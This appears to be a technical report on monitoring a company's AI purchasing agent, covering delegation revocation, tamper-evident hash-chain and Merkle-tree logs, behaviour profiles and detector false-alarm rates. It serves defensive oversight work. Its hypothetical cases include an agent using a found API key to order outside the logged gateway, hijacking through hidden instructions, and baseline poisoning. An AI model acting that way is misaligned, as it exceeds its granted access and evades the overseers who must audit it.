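where Lᵢ is the lifetime of the *i*-th token, or 100 minutes here. If the server never lets a new token outlast the one it came from, the delay falls to L₁, which is 60 minutes. If it also checks at each exchange whether anyone earlier in the chain has lost their authority, nobody can obtain a new token after 10:00, but those already issued still work until they expire.

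Capability chains have a similar problem. Agents can sign grants without telling anyone, so the company may have no list of the sub-agents it needs to stop. It can still revoke the purchasing agent's grant, and every chain that starts with that grant will fail if the ordering system checks the status of every grant in the chain, not just the last one.

Services also store permission decisions. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes attackers exploiting systems that check an agent's permissions only once, at startup. A service that checked the purchasing agent at 09:55 and keeps its session open all day will continue to accept orders after every token has expired. If the company cancels only the access token, the agent can also keep its access by using a refresh token to obtain a new one.

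Kalyanasundaram recommends that retiring an agent should automatically remove its sub-agents' identities and delegations. This only works if the company records the original delegation with every token and sub-agent derived from it. The company can test revocation by starting a chain of three agents, revoking the first, and measuring how long the third can still place an order.

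## Keeping a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions

To run that test, the company needs a reliable action log that records when each agent placed its last order. Behaviour profiles and compliance proofs depend on the same log, and both can mislead if orders are missing from it.

### What an entry should contain

Somebody who looks up the €480 toner order should find seven things:

| Item | Example |
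|---|---|
| Agent | purchasing-agent-1, version buyer-v2, running copy run-502 |
| Principal | head-buyer |
| Tool | "Place order" in the ordering system |
| Parameters, or a hash of them | Toner, supplier 12, €480 |
| Result | Accepted as order 8842 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 10:14:03 UTC |
| Authority used | Token 7731, which allows orders of up to €500 until 10:19 |

Many logs omit the principal and the authority. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that an entry such as "payment executed" doesn't show who asked for the payment or approved it. Their design, an individual draft for the IETF, also logs each change in an agent's authority as a separate entry. If the company cuts the limit to €300 at noon, an auditor can still see that a €480 order was allowed at 10:14. Each entry should identify the token without containing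 it, because anyone who reads the log could reuse a bearer token stored in it.

Parameters can include personal data and trade secrets, so *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual IETF draft, allows only their hash in the log, with the originals kept in a separate system. The hash needs a salt, as in selective disclosure, because an outsider could otherwise try every combination of 40 suppliers and 50,000 possible amounts up to €500, which is only 2 million. The company still needs the originals because it can't build a profile of order sizes from hashes.

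An action may also need two entries, one beforehand to record the decision to allow it and one afterwards to record the result. Sharif requires this for payments by systems that EU law classes as high-risk, because an entry written only afterwards doesn't show that anyone checked the action first. However, the recording software fills in the "before" label itself, so proving when it wrote the entry requires a timestamp from a third party.

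### Where to record actions

Four parts of the system can record what the agent does, and each has blind spots:

| Recorder | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the model writes about its actions | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| The agent framework, the program that runs the model's tool calls | Every call it runs, including failed ones, and the text that led to it | What a script does once the agent has started it |
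| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Every request and reply that passes through | Requests by another route, and work on local files |
| The receiving service | Every request that arrives, by any route, and its effect | Attempts that never arrive, and actions at other services |

An agent's own report is the weakest evidence of what it did. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) contrasts an agent's claim that it ran a database query with a signed hash of the exact request and reply. It calls the hash evidence that people can verify without trusting whoever produced it. That claim is too strong, because a dishonest recorder can hash a request it never sent.

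The framework's log is more useful for finding out why an agent did something, because it can include the documents the model was reading. But an intruder who takes over the agent's machine may be able to switch this log off. A gateway on another machine avoids that problem, and it can hold an order until it has written the log entry. The receiving service is the best source for what finally happened. For example, if the connection drops after the agent sends an order, the framework may record a timeout even though the service has accepted the order.

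Kühlewind and Birkholz want users, agents and services each to keep their own records, linked by a shared trace number. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Separate records would show which of the three agents departed from the request. The most important places to log the purchasing agent's actions are the gateway and the ordering system, and the framework's log can supplement them in investigations.

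### Linking entries in a hash chain

Suppose the gateway writes four entries one morning:

1. Check toner stock: two cartridges left.
2. Order toner for €480: accepted.
3. Order paper for €60: accepted.
4. Order pens for €35: refused.

In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it:

pᵢ = H(entry i−1)

If somebody changes €480 to €48 in entry 2, that entry's hash no longer matches the p₃ stored in entry 3. The forger can correct p₃, but this changes entry 3, so its hash no longer matches the p₄ in entry 4. Correcting p₄ as well makes the chain consistent again. If the gateway signs its entries, the forger also needs the gateway's private key to sign the three changed entries.

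Nothing follows entry 4, so somebody could delete it and leave a valid chain of three. To detect this, the company has to keep the newest hash somewhere else. Sharif recommends closing each session with one hash that covers all its earlier entries, and storing that hash in a separate system that only allows additions.

### AEBA's signed events

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) combines a hash chain with signatures that identify the agent. The draft presents AEBA as a counterpart to UEBA for agents and also covers baselines and peer groups for behaviour profiles. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI published the first version in April 2026 and the second in August. The draft is an individual submission, not a standard, and the current version expires in February 2027.

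An AEBA event for the toner order would work like this:

1. The framework creates a record with a random event number, the agent's identifier, the identifier of the environment it runs in, the time and the type of event. It adds the tool, its parameters and the result.
2. It adds a sequence number, which goes up by one with each of the agent's events, and the hash of the previous event.
3. It converts the record into a standard form with a fixed order of fields, so that the same data always gives the same hash.
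4. It signs the following text, in which the last item is the hash of the whole event:

   time, sequence number, agent, environment, SHA-256(event)

5. The software that collects the events verifies the signature and discards duplicates. The analysis software rejects events whose time is more than five minutes off, unless the company has a procedure for late ones.

An event can be signed with the agent's own key or with the framework's key. If the framework's key is used, the event has to name the framework as the signer. The framework's key is the better choice if the agent can't access it, because a misled agent could otherwise sign false events.

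The format has no required field for the principal or the authority used, so the company would have to add them. The format numbers events separately for each agent, so two copies running as purchasing-agent-1 may both produce event 14,823. Each copy would need its own identifier and chain, with a link to the shared name.

Short-lived keys also make old events harder to verify. If the agent signs with its SPIFFE key, which changes about every 30 minutes, an auditor checking a year-old order needs the certificate from the half hour when it was signed. The company would have to archive about 48 certificates a day for each running copy of the agent. It would also have to show that the agent signed the event before the certificate expired, because someone who later obtained the old key could sign events with false dates. The draft includes no test results, so it is better evidence of what an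 event format needs than of how well this one works.

### Arranging entries in a Merkle tree

To check one order in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every entry between it and a hash they trust. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) uses one for public logs of website certificates, which let website owners spot certificates wrongly issued in their name.

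The gateway first hashes each of the four entries:

a = H(0, entry 1), b = H(0, entry 2), c = H(0, entry 3), d = H(0, entry 4)

It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together to get the root:

ab = H(1, a, b)

cd = H(1, c, d)

root = H(1, ab, cd)

The 0 marks the hash of an entry and the 1 marks the hash of a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

Suppose the toner supplier has a trusted copy of the root and wants to confirm that the log contains its order. The company sends it entry 2 and the hashes *a* and *cd*. The supplier computes *b* from the entry, *ab* from *a* and *b*, and the root from *ab* and *cd*. If the result equals the trusted root, entry 2 is in the log. The supplier doesn't see the other entries. AEBA's random event number could serve as a salt, which would keep the supplier from guessing entry 1 and checking the guess against *a*.

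If somebody changes €480 to €48, *b*, *ab* and the root change. An auditor who kept the original hashes can find the altered entry quickly. The hash *cd* is unchanged, so the change is in entry 1 or 2, and *a* is unchanged, so it must be entry 2.

The number of hashes in such a proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. For a year's 43,800 orders, with one entry each, the supplier needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

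The tree can also show that a log has only grown. Say the gateway adds three more entries. The root of the first four becomes the left half of the new tree:

new root = H(1, old root, hash of entries 5 to 7)

An auditor who has the old root needs only the hash of the three new entries to check that the first four are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

### Publishing the root

Neither structure stops an operator who controls the whole log from rewriting it. The company could change the toner order, recompute every hash and sign everything again with its own keys, and the new log would pass every internal check. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a proposed log of events such as an agent's creation and revocation, has the platform that issued the agent's identity sign the entries, so the agent can't forge them but the platform still could.

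The company therefore has to give the root to somebody outside its control before it has a reason to change the log. It could email the root to its insurer or publish it. If it later rewrites an entry, the log's root will no longer match the one it shared.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF approved in June, describes a more formal arrangement. An outside transparency service checks who signed a statement, adds the statement to a log that only grows and returns a signed receipt. The statement can be just a hash, so the service needn't see any orders. The architecture is intended for statements about software, but Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' records too.

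An outside log can also show inconsistent versions of itself to different people, as Laurie and colleagues warn. The company could do the same by sending the insurer one root and an auditor another. Each would find a log that matched their root, so they would notice only if they compared roots. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that each new root extends the previous one before they sign it. The insurer can refuse any root that lacks the signatures of, say, two witnesses it trusts. A company can also register its roots with several transparency services, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest.

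Until the company publishes a root, it can still change the entries that the root will cover. Publishing every half hour would limit this window to 30 minutes and produce 17,520 roots a year, or about 560 kilobytes. It would also help with the expiring certificates. An event signed just before a key change has about 30 minutes until its certificate expires, and the next root would show that the event existed by then. Publishing on a fixed schedule, even when there are no orders, avoids revealing when the agent is active.

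A company may have to delete personal data that it has logged. Sharif replaces such an entry with a marker that keeps the original hash, so the rest of the chain still verifies, but nobody can check what the entry contained. It seems cleaner to keep personal details outside the log and log only a hash of the details combined with a random number. The company can then delete the details and the random number without changing the log.

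### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every action the agent took. Hashes, signatures and published roots protect integrity, but a log can pass checks on all three and still lack actions that were never recorded.

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a supplier's API key in a file and writes a script that orders directly from that supplier. The order doesn't pass through the gateway, so the gateway doesn't log it. Every hash in the log is still correct and every published root still matches, so checking them won't reveal the missing order.

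AEBA uses gaps in the sequence numbers to detect missing events. This works if an event disappears between the framework and the collecting software, but not if the framework never creates the event, because the next event then gets its number. The five-minute rule can also cause gaps. If the network fails for ten minutes, for example, the analysis software may reject genuine events that arrive late.

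The best protection is to close the other routes. The company can set its network to let the agent's machine connect only to the gateway, and keep the suppliers' keys in the gateway. The ordering system can also refuse any order without the gateway's signature.

The company should then compare the log with records that somebody else keeps. Say the gateway's log contains 120 orders for one day, the ordering system has 121 and suppliers send invoices for 122. One order probably reached the ordering system without passing through the gateway, and another went straight to a supplier. The company should match individual order numbers, not just totals, because a missing order and a duplicate would cancel out in the totals.

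Comparing records fails if the other party keeps none or lies. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude. Comparing records also works better for some actions than for others. An order leaves an invoice and a payment, but if the agent reads a confidential contract through an unmonitored route, the only trace may be in the file server's own log.

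## Building a behaviour profile of an agent

Once the company has checked its log against the invoices, it can use the log to learn how the purchasing agent usually behaves. It has to decide whose behaviour to describe, choose what to measure, collect records from a period without known trouble, fit a statistical model to those records and set a rule for updating the model.

### Whose behaviour to describe

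The company could keep one profile for purchasing-agent-1, one for each version, one for each type of task, or one for a group of similar agents. A narrow profile is more precise but is based on less data. Two weeks at 120 orders a day give 1,680 orders. If 5% are for toner, the toner profile has only 84 orders, and a step that the agent takes in every tenth toner order appears about eight times. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which maps how AI agents move from one action to the next, leaves out actions that occurred fewer than 20 times. By that standard, the company would need almost five weeks of toner orders to learn what usually follows this step.

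One profile per version is usually the best starting point, because a new model or new instructions can suddenly change the agent's behaviour. The company can also profile a type of task separately, such as answering suppliers' questions, once it has enough records and the work is clearly different. It should still track daily spending across all versions of the deployed agent, since two versions running side by side share one limit.

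A profile also needs to be tied to a stable name for the agent, because one tied to the agent's short-lived SPIFFE key would never accumulate enough history to be useful. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, likewise advises tying behaviour to identity, because behaviour alone doesn't reliably distinguish agents from other software.

### What to measure

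A feature is one measurement that goes into the profile. For the purchasing agent, useful ones include:

| Feature | Example | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Share of calls that go to each tool | The agent has started running scripts |
| Order of calls | How often a stock check comes before an order | The agent is buying without checking |
| Data volume | Kilobytes read from the contracts folder | Somebody is using the agent to copy files |
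| Destinations | Suppliers contacted, and how orders divide among them | Hidden instructions favour one supplier |
| Timing | Orders per hour | The agent is stuck in a loop |
| Failures | Share of requests that the ordering system refuses | The agent is testing what it can get away with |

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a system that uses several features of this kind. For non-human identities, it checks for first-time events, such as a connection to a new destination, and for abnormal volumes. For people, it checks for new devices and for activity at hours they almost never work.

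The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated the orders are. It is the sum of the suppliers' squared shares of the orders. If the agent divides its orders equally among 40 suppliers, the index is 40 × (1/40)² = 0.025. If half the orders go to one supplier and the other 39 share the rest equally, the index is about 0.26. The index could reveal that something is steering the agent towards one approved supplier, even if every order is within the limits.

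None of these features would expose the toner order based on planted stock figures, but a measurement from another source might, such as toner bought per thousand pages printed.

### Collecting a clean period

The clean period should include the agent's normal busy spells, such as the end of the month, and nobody should change the agent during it. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) analysed 347 tasks by one agent system over eight days, with its instructions frozen throughout. Freezing the instructions was sensible, but eight days would be too short for a purchasing agent with a monthly cycle.

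Before using the records, somebody should compare a sample of the orders with what staff needed, so that existing misbehaviour doesn't become part of the profile.

### Isolation Forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced Isolation Forest in 2008. It finds unusual data points by splitting the data with random cuts. Because unusual points are few and different, it takes fewer cuts to separate them from the rest. The company could describe each hour of the agent's work by its number of orders, total spending, number of suppliers, data read and refused requests. Two weeks would give 336 hourly data points.

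*RIFT* (2026) sets out how the algorithm builds each tree:

1. It draws a random sample of the hours. The original version used 256, according to *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020).
2. It picks a feature at random, then a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample, and divides the hours at that value.
3. It divides each part again in the same way, until every hour is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

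Suppose a small sample has hours with 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 40 orders. A random cut between 3 and 40 has an 89% chance (33/37) of falling between 7 and 40, which isolates the hour with 40 orders. The hour with 5 orders needs at least two cuts, because it has neighbours on both sides.

The algorithm builds many trees and counts how many cuts it takes to reach hour *x* in each. The average is E[h(x)], and the anomaly score is

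s(x, n) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where *n* is the sample size and c(n) is the number of cuts to expect on average:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12 and c is about 10.25. An ordinary hour that takes 11 cuts scores 2^(−11/10.25), or about 0.48, while an hour that takes only four cuts scores about 0.76. If several hours are still together when a tree reaches its maximum depth, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to separate them. For ten hours, this is c(10), or about 3.9.

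*A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) explains that a score close to 1 suggests an anomaly, while one well below 0.5 suggests normal behaviour. The company still has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If it sets this at the score that 1% of hours in the clean period exceeded, it can expect a false alarm about every four days.

Hourly totals don't show the order of events, so five stock checks and five orders look the same whether the agent checked before or after ordering. The method also misses misbehaviour that is common enough to have many neighbours.

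The forest has another weakness when the company fits it to clean data. Liu and colleagues report that the method works well even if the training data contain no anomalies, but all the cuts lie within the range of those data. If the busiest hour in the clean period had 15 orders, later hours with 16 and 200 orders take the same path through every tree, provided their other features lead to the same branches. They get the same score, although the second is far more alarming. The company should therefore add a measure that keeps increasing beyond the training range, such as the number of standard deviations from the average.

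### Markov chains

A Markov chain describes the order of the agent's steps with a table that gives, for each tool call, the probability of every possible next call. To fit one, the company counts how often each call followed another during the clean period. If the agent compared prices after 900 of 1,000 stock checks, placed an order after 80% of price comparisons and saved the confirmation after 70% of orders, the probabilities of those transitions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

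A run with *k* transitions, whose probabilities are p₁ to pₖ, gets the score

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare transitions have large negative logarithms, so they raise the score. A run that checks stock, compares prices, places an order and saves the confirmation scores

(0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.23

Now suppose the agent compares prices, reads a local file that contains a supplier's API key, and starts a script that uses it. If these two transitions have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is

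(4.61 + 3.91) / 2 = 4.26

A transition that never occurred in the clean period would have a probability of zero and an infinite score. To prevent this, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds one to every count, a method called Laplace smoothing. An unseen transition then scores lower in a profile with less data. With 1,000 stock checks and eight possible next steps, it gets a probability of 1/1,008 and scores 6.9. With 20 stock checks, it gets 1/28 and scores 3.3.

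Averaging can hide a short attack in a long run. If the agent makes the two rare transitions and 60 ordinary ones that average 0.23, the whole run scores only 0.36. The company can instead score every two or three consecutive transitions. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* raises an alert whenever the next step is not among the most likely ones.

A basic Markov chain also predicts the next step from the current one alone. Suppose the agent normally compares prices either after a stock check, when it intends to buy, or after a colleague's question, when it only needs to give a quote. If it receives a question, compares prices and then places an order, each transition is common but the sequence is not. A chain that uses the last two steps could detect this, but with six tools it would have 216 probabilities to estimate instead of 36. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*,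 which estimates how reliably agents finish tasks, uses a statistical measure called the Akaike information criterion to decide whether the better fit justifies the extra probabilities. The same measure is useful for building a behaviour profile.

Amounts, suppliers and timing don't affect the score. An order for €480 scores the same as one for €4.80, and 200 orders in three minutes score the same as 200 over a day.

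A rare step can also be a good one. Deng sorted the 3,015 steps in his data into exploring, executing, planning and verifying. After an execution step, the agent executed again in 68% of cases, which would score 0.39, and verified its work in only 2.1%, which would score 3.9. A profile built from these data would therefore raise an alarm when the agent verified its work straight after executing a step, even though all 20 tasks in which it did so succeeded.

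Isolation Forest can use amounts but loses the order of steps, and a Markov chain does the opposite, so it makes sense to run both. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) proposes this combination to profile each agent, but gives no details or test results for it.

### What is different about agents

Profiling people is already difficult. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), people's habits change, and a model trained on one company's staff rarely works at another. Telling misuse from legitimate but unusual work also requires knowing the person's role and current task, so existing systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

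Specialists disagree about whether agents are easier to profile. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) considers them more predictable in some respects, because they work towards set objectives within set constraints. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper about the security company's own product, points out that two runs of the same workflow may consist of completely different steps. Both seem right about the purchasing agent. Its suppliers and order sizes should be fairly stable, but the steps it takes to place an order may depend on what it finds.

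For a task with many legitimate routes, the company can rely more on outcomes and on conditions that every route must meet. For example, it can check that the agent looked at the stock at some point before ordering. It can also group similar tools into broader steps, as Deng does. But broad groups hide details, since ordering toner and changing a supplier's bank details both count as "executing".

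#### Agents that live for minutes

Exabeam's product usually needs about 14 days of activity before it raises alarms based on a baseline, although some rules need 7 or 28 days and others need none. An agent that exists for only a few minutes never builds up that much history. Exabeam acknowledges this gap and says it is inherent in any method that relies on an entity's history.

This is true if every running copy counts as a new entity, but the company can pool the copies' records by version. For example, the purchasing agent may start the stock-checking sub-agent stock-v1 120 times a day. Each copy runs for minutes, but after two weeks the company has records of 1,680 runs of that version to compare with each new run. *PersonaAgent* (2026) uses a similar idea for payments, pooling evidence about new and rarely seen parties by topic.

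A new type of agent has no history to pool, so the company can give it a declared task scope, a list of what the task should involve, before it starts. For stock-v1, the scope might be "read the stock database, at most 50 queries, no other connections". Any attempt to contact a supplier is then a violation, even on the first run. Ramil and colleagues likewise compare an agent's response time with the maximum declared in its documentation.

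A peer group can also supply a starting profile. The company could use the purchasing agent at another branch if it does similar work. The comparison is less useful if both agents run on the same model or read the same price lists, because a bad update or hidden instructions could affect both at once.

#### No working hours

For an agent that works around the clock, the delay between its trigger and its action is a more useful measure than features such as "activity outside office hours", which mean little. If the agent normally orders within two minutes of a low-stock warning, an order with no warning before it deserves attention at any time of day.

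#### Sudden changes after an update

Suppose the head buyer tells the agent to collect three quotes before each order. The agent now makes two extra price comparisons in a row, although moving from one comparison straight to another had a probability of 0.05. An order that follows the new instruction scores about 1.3 on the old Markov chain, almost six times the usual 0.23, and every order may raise an alarm.

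Changing the model can have a similar effect. Deng reports that larger models tend to verify their work more often, and *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* draws a separate chain for each model it tests. The company should therefore start a new profile for each version. Before the new version goes live, the company can run it on a few hundred past requests with the ordering tool disconnected to build a first profile and see which habits have changed.

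The company can record the exact time and contents of each update to an agent, whereas a person's habits can change without anybody knowing when or why.

### Updating the profile

If the company never updates the profile, ordinary changes in the business will cause more and more false alarms. If it updates the profile automatically, an attacker can train it to classify misbehaviour as normal, which is called baseline poisoning.

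Sharif's AEBA draft addresses this with two profiles, which it calls baselines. The short-term baseline covers the last 24 hours and the long-term one the last 90 days, and the software must compare new events with both. Suppose an attacker makes the purchasing agent place 1% more orders each day. After 41 days, daily orders have risen from 120 to 180. That is only 1% above the short-term baseline, but 35% above the long-term one, which averages about 133 orders a day.

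If a company updates its agent every month, a 90-day baseline would cover about three versions. The company could keep the 90-day baseline for features that should stay the same after an update, such as daily spending and how orders are divided among suppliers, and start a new baseline with each version for features that an update may change, such as the order of tool calls.

AEBA also requires a signed event for every change to the agent's code or model. A sudden change in behaviour without such an event is a warning sign. A change in behaviour that follows a signed event is not necessarily harmless, because an attacker could wait for a genuine update and hide behind it.

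The draft's minimum baseline covers the rate and mix of events, the variety of tools, the computation used per task, the concentration of payments, the agent's schedule and its peer groups. An authority recognised by the data's users must sign each group's membership list, so that an agent can't claim to belong to a group with looser norms. The software combines the agent's event rate, event types, choice of tools and agreement with its peers into a score from 0 to 1. The draft lets each implementer choose the weights. A score of 1 means the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so larger deviations can't score higher, as with Isolation Forest.

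In Sharif's worked example, an online shop's agent normally makes payments of around $40 and produces eight events a minute. Hidden instructions make it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds. The new recipient, the rarely used payment service, the high rate and the unusual share of payments trigger an alert that recommends suspending the agent.

The clearest sign is the amount, $5,000 instead of $40, but the detection steps don't use it and the minimum baseline has no field for it. A company that adopts the format should add one. By the end of those 30 seconds, the agent has tried to send $75,000. A fixed limit like the purchasing agent's €500 would have blocked the first payment.

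Whatever baselines it uses, the company should keep flagged activity out of the training data until somebody has reviewed it. The company should also save each version of the profile. *PersonaAgent* releases its updated profiles as complete packages and can restore the previous one if a release causes problems. After an attack, the company could also return to a profile saved before the attack began.

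### Exabeam's three tiers

Exabeam sells software that applies behaviour analytics to both people and agents. It divides agents into three tiers according to how they fit into a company's systems:

| Tier | Examples | Whose behaviour it profiles | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside chatbots | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | The person using the chatbot | Each service logs different details |
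| 2. Agents that work inside company systems | Claude Code, custom agents | The agent's tasks, across its credentials | One agent can look like several |
| 3. "Digital workers" | Devin, OpenClaw | The agent, through its own user account | A new account has no baseline yet |

Tier 2 is the hardest. An agent may use an API key for one system and a service account for another, so its actions appear under unrelated names. Exabeam is developing software that would mark each action with the agent's identity, but says linking all of an agent's credentials is still a research problem. In its example, an attacker takes over a code-review agent and uses it to approve malicious changes. The current product can flag unusual use of the agent's account. The planned one would also flag that the agent approved a change without first analysing the code, the kind of departure a Markov chain can detect.

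Exabeam applies its existing rules for human users to agents in tier 3. Buyers should check which of those rules assume working hours or a human pace, since Sharif estimates that agents produce between ten and a thousand times as many events as people.

The purchasing agent is in tier 3 when it uses its own account in the ordering system, and in tier 2 when it logs in to suppliers with their API keys. Sending all its requests through one gateway, which records the agent's name each time, would avoid much of the problem. The white paper describes what the product is meant to detect but gives no measured detection rates.

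### What the profile reveals about people

The purchasing agent acts on requests from staff, so its records also describe them, and a profile of its work for one person is in effect a profile of that person. A request for a wrist support may reveal a health problem, and the times of requests show who works late.

Detailed monitoring makes this worse. Exabeam's product reads ChatGPT's logs for business customers, which include users' email addresses and whole conversations. The software Exabeam is developing for custom agents would also record prompts and reasoning steps. A profile that counts orders per hour doesn't require any of this data.

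Sharif requires companies that use AEBA to keep personal data in events to a minimum, encrypt stored events, control and record access to them, and delete them as the law requires. The draft also warns that a baseline can itself reveal how users behave and recommends treating it as confidential. It prefers hashed identifiers to names where these are enough to link events. Anybody with a staff list could guess the input of an ordinary hash, however, so a keyed hash is better. It needs a secret key, which the company can keep away from the analysts:

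pseudonym = H(key, email address)

The analysts can then see that one unnamed person's requests have suddenly tripled, which may mean somebody has taken over the account. If they need the name, a second employee can look it up and record the reason.

Pseudonyms don't help much if the other details identify the person. If only one employee in the legal department orders supplies, the department label identifies that employee. The company can combine small departments and leave out the text of requests. A 90-day baseline requires only daily or hourly totals, so the company can also delete the detailed events once it has computed the features, unless it needs them for an investigation or for its accounts.

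The company should also decide in advance to use the profile for security and not to judge employees' work, and it should tell staff what it records. Otherwise staff may go back to ordering supplies without the agent, and the company would lose the records it needs to monitor its purchases.

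## Testing whether a profile detects misbehaviour

A behaviour profile is only useful if somebody acts on its alarms, and people stop acting on them when nearly all are false. Before relying on its profile, the company needs to know how much misbehaviour the profile catches and how often it flags honest work.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, each of them one job from start to finish, and attackers hijack ten of these. The company's detector catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

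0.90 × 10 = 9 correct alarms

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

That makes about 1,009 alarms a day, of which only 9, or 0.9%, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = db / (db + f(1 − b))

For half the alarms to be correct, there must be as many false alarms as correct ones, which requires a false-alarm rate of 9/99,990, or about 0.009%.

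| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 50% |

Catching more of the hijacked sessions would hardly help, because a detector that caught all ten would add only one correct alarm to a list of about a thousand. Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluding that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's error rates while forgetting how rare attacks are.

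A single purchasing agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. It places 120 orders a day, or 3,600 in 30 days. If an attacker causes one of these orders and the detector performs as before, the company gets 36 false alarms that month and probably one correct alarm. Only about 2% of alarms are right, but somebody can easily check one or two a day. After 40 false alarms, though, the reviewer may no longer look closely.

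### Experience with monitoring people

Companies have used behaviour analytics on their staff for years, but the evidence on how well it works is mostly indirect. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that data mining was popular for intrusion detection when Axelsson wrote, but that no such technique proved viable because none had a low enough false-alarm rate. Erbacher adds that specialists still don't agree on what a low rate is.

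*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) deals with attackers who use the legitimate tools already on a computer, much as a hijacked agent does. Its detector produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected, which they later attributed to the base rate. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, experts say general anomaly detection has a mixed record in cybersecurity. Human-written descriptions of known attacks have historically worked better. The experts still favour anomaly detection for threats nobody has seen before, because nobody can describe those in advance.

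None of these sources gives a detection rate for UEBA on people, so a vendor's long experience with human users isn't evidence that its product will work on agents.

### Four studies of agents

Researchers have started to measure detection on agents directly. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the normal workflows of two agents and checks new runs against them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trains classifiers on honest and attacked sessions. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to find errors in an agent's run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain to estimate whether an agent is about to break a safety rule.

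| System | Tested on | Misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | New tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceAegis* | Simulated procurement agent | Malicious or misdirected steps | 93% | About 7% | No |
| Zavrak's best classifier | Agents handling calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches | Altered tool inputs and outputs | 93% | 7% | Yes |
| *TrajAD* | Agents doing 13 tasks, from maths to housework | Inserted errors, not attacks | 82% | About one verdict in six was wrong | Yes, in one extra test |
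| *ProbGuard* | Driving software in a simulator | Traffic violations and collisions | All seven scenarios | 0% to 100%, depending on the threshold | No |

A 7% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the large company, which would get about 7,000 false alarms a day along with its nine correct ones. The purchasing agent would cause about eight false alarms a day.

#### TraceAegis

The procurement agent in this study is the closest to the purchasing agent. It works for a fictional car maker, where it assigns each request to the equipment or services division, looks up the budget, chooses a purchasing method and submits the request. TraceAegis learns from normal runs the order in which the agent uses its tools. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each step makes sense, and the system flags any run that breaks the order or the conditions.

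Half of the 300 abnormal runs contained steps that never occurred in normal ones, for example because the agent obeyed a malicious reply from a tool. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught all 150. In the other half, the agent used familiar steps wrongly, such as sending a request for an audit service to the equipment division. TraceAegis caught 130 of these, while DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 84.

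Liu and colleagues don't state a false-alarm rate, but their precision and accuracy figures imply about 7%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, TraceAegis raised false alarms on 1% of normal runs, but it caught only 109 of the 150 subtler cases. In a trial at a technology company, the system found 132 of 140 planted anomalies. This is encouraging, but without a count of false alarms we can't tell whether the system would have been practical for the company to use.

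#### Zavrak's classifiers

This study shows how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. A classifier that saw only metadata (tool names, reply lengths and a hash of the parameters) then scored 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. The same method scored 0.64 on tasks it had not seen before, because the classifier had mostly learned which tools went with which task.

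Classifiers that also had access to the requests and replies did much better. The best, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 on new tasks. A profile that only counts calls is better for staff privacy but would therefore miss many attacks of this kind. For purchasing, recording amounts, suppliers and delivery addresses, but not whole conversations, seems a reasonable compromise.

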